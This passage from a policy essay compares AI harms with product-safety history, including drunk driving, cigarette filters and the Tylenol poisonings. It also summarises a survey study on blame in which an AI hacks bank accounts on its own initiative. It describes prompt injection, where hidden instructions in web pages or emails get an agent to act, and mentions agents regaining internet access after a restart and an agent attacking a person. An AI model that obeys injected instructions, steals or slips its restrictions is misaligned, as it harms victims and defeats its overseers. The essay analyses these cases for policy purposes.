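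Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, which probably helped put the blame on OpenAI. Many victims of AI harm will have no such records, because the developer often holds the only full record.

### Changing the product or the user

Drunk driving is the best exception to the rule that design works better than campaigns. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Over the following years, states increased penalties, lowered the legal blood alcohol limit and raised the drinking age to 21. Deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 10,000 in 2019, although Americans drove roughly twice as far. Safer cars explain part of that drop, but they would not by themselves have reduced drunk driving's share of all road deaths, which fell from nearly half to less than three in ten.

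Almost none of this involved changing the car. Some devices stop a car from starting when the driver has been drinking, but courts mostly order them for people who already have a conviction. The campaign also suited alcohol companies, which would much rather talk about irresponsible drinkers than about alcohol, though a remedy that suits an industry can still work.

The campaign against drunk driving worked because drunk driving is easy to define, drivers know when they are doing it, and police can test for it at the roadside. The closest AI equivalent is asking Grok to undress a colleague in a photo, which is just as clear an act. X also holds a record of the request, so punishing users could do some good there. A campaign telling people to supervise their agents more carefully would have none of these advantages, because inattention is hard to define, hard to notice in oneself and hard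 to test for.

Design changes can also fail. Cigarette companies added filters and sold "light" brands, but smokers responded by drawing harder or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no sign that fifty years of changes to the cigarette had benefited public health. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws did far more. AI safeguards that a user can avoid by rewording a request may work more like cigarette filters than seat belts.

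### The Tylenol poisonings

In cars and cigarettes the product was dangerous in ordinary use. The painkiller Tylenol was safe until a stranger poisoned it.

On 29 September 1982 Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old from a Chicago suburb, died after taking an Extra-Strength Tylenol capsule. Three members of another family, Adam, Stanley and Theresa Janus, took capsules from a single bottle that day and also died, as did three other women in the area. A nurse who went to the Janus house found the bottle, with six capsules missing, and a receipt from the same day. Four of the 44 capsules left in the bottle contained nearly three times a fatal dose of cyanide.

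The poisoned capsules had come from two factories, one in Pennsylvania and one in Texas, so the poison was probably not added at either. Police concluded that somebody had taken bottles from shops, put cyanide in some capsules and returned the bottles to the shelves. *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) describes police cars driving through Chicago with loudspeakers to warn people.

By 5 October Johnson & Johnson, which owned the brand, had recalled Tylenol nationwide, a recall valued at about $100 million, and offered a $100,000 reward. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Held Liable for Tylenol Recall*, a judge ruled that its insurers owed nothing for the recall because the company had chosen not to buy more expensive recall cover. She also observed that the recall protected Tylenol's market share as well as the public. Nobody has been charged with the murders. A man was convicted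 of trying to extort $1 million from the company, but prosecutors never proved that he was the poisoner.

Johnson & Johnson could, entirely justifiably, blame an outsider. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), agreed that the packaging had met all its requirements, as it later noted in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). It still changed the requirements on 5 November, about five weeks after the first death, ordering makers of most non-prescription medicines to use packaging that visibly shows if somebody has opened it.

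The drug industry spent between $500 million and $1 billion on new equipment and packaging, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jitters in drug industry over new Tylenol case may be short lived*. Even the lower figure is more than $70 million for each person who died in Chicago, so the spending made sense only if it prevented later poisonings or won back customers. Both were reasonable to expect, because hundreds of copycat attacks on medicines and other products followed the murders.

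The new packages did not prevent every death. In February 1986 Diane Elsroth, who was 23, took two Tylenol capsules for a headache at the home of her boyfriend's parents in New York State and died of cyanide poisoning. Her boyfriend had opened the package and noticed nothing wrong with the glued box, the plastic band round the bottle's neck or the foil underneath. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Rejected New Tamper-Resistant Capsule in 1984* reports that Johnson & Johnson had considered a capsule whose halves were locked together with sound waves, but decided it was no better than the three seals. After Elsroth's death the company stopped making non-prescription capsules.

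Her estate sued the manufacturer and the supermarket and lost to both without a trial in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (Goettel, 1988). The estate argued that after 1982 the supermarket should have kept Tylenol behind the counter. Judge Goettel answered that the same duty would apply to nearly everything in the shop, and that a poisoner who found medicines too difficult might turn to fruit and vegetables in open crates.

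In Washington State in 1986, Stella Nickell poisoned painkiller capsules to kill her husband for insurance money, and both he and a stranger who took some died. A court sentenced her to 90 years in prison under a law against product tampering that Congress had passed after the Chicago murders. In 1989 the FDA began requiring two protective features on packages of unsealed capsules.

Then in 1991 two people in the same state died after swallowing fake capsules of the cold medicine Sudafed that contained cyanide. They took them even though the foil on the package had been cut, the capsules were too big and had no logo, and the powder inside was the wrong colour. In *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), the FDA required makers to seal every non-prescription capsule of this kind. It also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident",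 to remind people that no package is tamper-proof. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Families of three of the Chicago victims sued Johnson & Johnson in 1983, as their lawyers, Corboy & Demetrio, recount in *The Tylenol Cyanide Deaths and the Legacy of the Lawsuits*. The company settled in 1991 for an undisclosed sum but still maintained that it could not have anticipated or prevented the crime.

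### What the poisonings suggest about malicious uses of AI

The FDA did not have to catch the Tylenol killer, or decide that Johnson & Johnson was at fault, before it required manufacturers to use tamper-resistant packaging. Only manufacturers could protect every bottle at once. The same reasoning supports requiring AI developers to monitor for misuse by people like the spies who used Claude, whom no American court is likely to reach.

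A safety seal works because the buyer checks it, and someone about to swallow a capsule has good reason to. In most misuse of AI, the customer is the attacker and the victim never sees the product. Prompt injection is closer to the Tylenol poisonings. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. The customer is innocent, and someone else has tampered with what the product takes in. A developer could copy the medicine makers by having the agent show its user which instructions it is about to follow. But some users will approve them without looking, just as the Sudafed victims missed the cut foil, so it would be better if the agent could not act on strangers' instructions at all.

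Goettel's worry about fruit and vegetables applies to AI too, since attackers can move to whatever is easiest. The record for medicines is better than he feared. The FDA reported in 1994 that all known deaths from contaminated non-prescription drugs involved capsules, so the killers had not moved on to better protected medicines. Many were probably imitating a famous crime rather than looking for the best method. People who want to misuse AI can switch products more easily than poisoners can, so a rule for AI would need to cover all developers, as the packaging rule covered nearly the whole industry.

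The FDA also considered banning hard capsules and decided against it. Many people find capsules easier to swallow than tablets, some drugs do not work well in any other form, and a ban might have made buyers careless about other products. Similar arguments count against removing every dangerous ability from AI models, although the worst misuse of AI could kill far more people than one poisoned bottle could.

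### Whom people blame when an AI hacks a bank

Companies that blame their users also need the public to agree. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether it does in five online experiments with 689 participants in total from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system steals millions of dollars by hacking bank accounts, then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on questions such as how much each had caused the theft and how much each was to blame.

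The second experiment gave each of about 160 people one of three versions of the story. In the misuse version, a man called Henry Brown tells the AI to break into accounts at the bank. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he only tells the AI that he needs money for his political projects, and the AI decides on its own to seek money and influence.

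| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People therefore seem likely to accept blaming the user as a defence for misuse but mostly reject it for misalignment. The defence still has some force in the misalignment versions, where participants gave Brown about 50 out of 100 for making a vague request or simply talking about his plans.

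Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to rob the bank, participants gave the AI a blame score of about 25, half of what Brown got for the same request. Participants seem to hold people to a higher standard than machines, which helps a company that wants to blame its customer.

The developer appeared only in the fourth experiment. In the misuse story, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment story, the developer skipped the tests, and the user left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both stories. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly in the misalignment story, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. Participants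 still blamed the malicious user more than the developer, but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the harm.

The way the researchers described the AI also affected the ratings. In the last experiment, they described it as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the misalignment story, that change alone cut the user's blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. Ratings that change this much with the wording are a weak guide to what a jury would decide after weeks of evidence.

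Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that people from other countries might answer differently, and that survey answers may not match what people do. Their stories also described one kind of crime and stated as fact who had decided what, which the two sides of a real case often dispute. Shambaugh could only estimate the odds that the agent that attacked him had acted without direction.

They argue that their results run against the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. That shows the public would usually find someone to blame. Matthias asked whether anyone deserves the blame, which a survey can't settle. The AI's high blame scores, such as 74 out of 100, are also a problem for victims, because a machine cannot pay compensation.

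### Where older products give little guidance

Regulators of cars and medicines learned from injuries that kept happening. The FDA tightened its packaging rules three times, after seven deaths, then three, then two. An AI disaster might come without smaller ones before it, so a regulator could not count on having three attempts. Nuclear power is a better precedent than cars, because Congress passed a law on compensation for nuclear accidents in 1957, before any commercial reactor had suffered a serious one. But the law also capped what the operators would have to pay, so this early action helped the industry too.

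Product histories also mostly cover things that people buy. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so a history of factories would fit that case better. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Union Carbide, the American majority owner of the company that ran the plant, blamed sabotage by a worker, an explanation that many people who have studied the disaster reject. A company may therefore blame an individual even when there is no customer to blame.

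Cars and cigarettes do not choose what to do next. The law has old rules for animals and employees, which do make choices, but neither is a close match for autonomous AI. A dog cannot plan a theft over several days, as an AI might, and an employee, unlike an AI, can go to prison for doing so.

The fixes for older products also lasted because the danger mostly stayed the same. A collapsible steering column keeps working because crashes don't adapt to it. Poisoners did adapt, but slowly and one at a time, whereas OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart in July. The histories of bank fraud and computer security are more useful here, because companies in those fields never expect to finish, and they budget for new attacks every year.

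### Choosing the cases

Most people who compare AI with other products already know how the older cases ended. Cigarettes and cars without seat belts are famous because their makers turned out to be wrong, so a list of such cases will make blaming the user look like a trick.

Suppose 100 manufacturers blamed their users and 20 of them were hiding a defect (these figures are invented). The public remembers 15 of those 20 cases, but only one of the 80 in which the manufacturer was right, because people rarely write about customers who really did misuse a product, for example by standing on the top rung of a ladder. Someone who looks back at the 16 remembered cases will find that 94 percent of the manufacturers were hiding a defect, when the figure for all 100 is 20 percent.

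In the 1980s, American drivers reported that the Audi 5000 shot forward by itself. A television programme covered the story in 1986, and Audi's American sales fell by more than 80 percent between 1985 and 1991. Federal investigators concluded in 1989 that in most such cases drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to press the brake. Audi had been right to blame its drivers, but changing the design was still a good idea. The company had fitted a lock that kept the car in park until the driver's foot was on the brake, and cars now have one as standard.

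Defenders of AI companies also choose cases that suit them, such as hammers, telephones and pens, for which blaming the maker would be silly. Guns are a fairer test because their history is still disputed. American law has largely accepted that the person who fires the gun is to blame, but people still argue about whether that was wise.

AI cases have a similar bias. The Hugging Face and Grok cases made headlines because the developer's part was so large or so strange, while few people hear about most of the accounts Anthropic bans for hacking.

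This bias affects arguments about how a harm happens less than it affects arguments from precedent. Automatic protection works when people are inattentive, whether or not any carmaker ever lied about it. The tobacco comparison is persuasive mostly because documents showed what the companies knew while they were asking for more research. Courts and investigators can ask an AI company for the same kind of evidence, which would matter just as much without the tobacco precedent.
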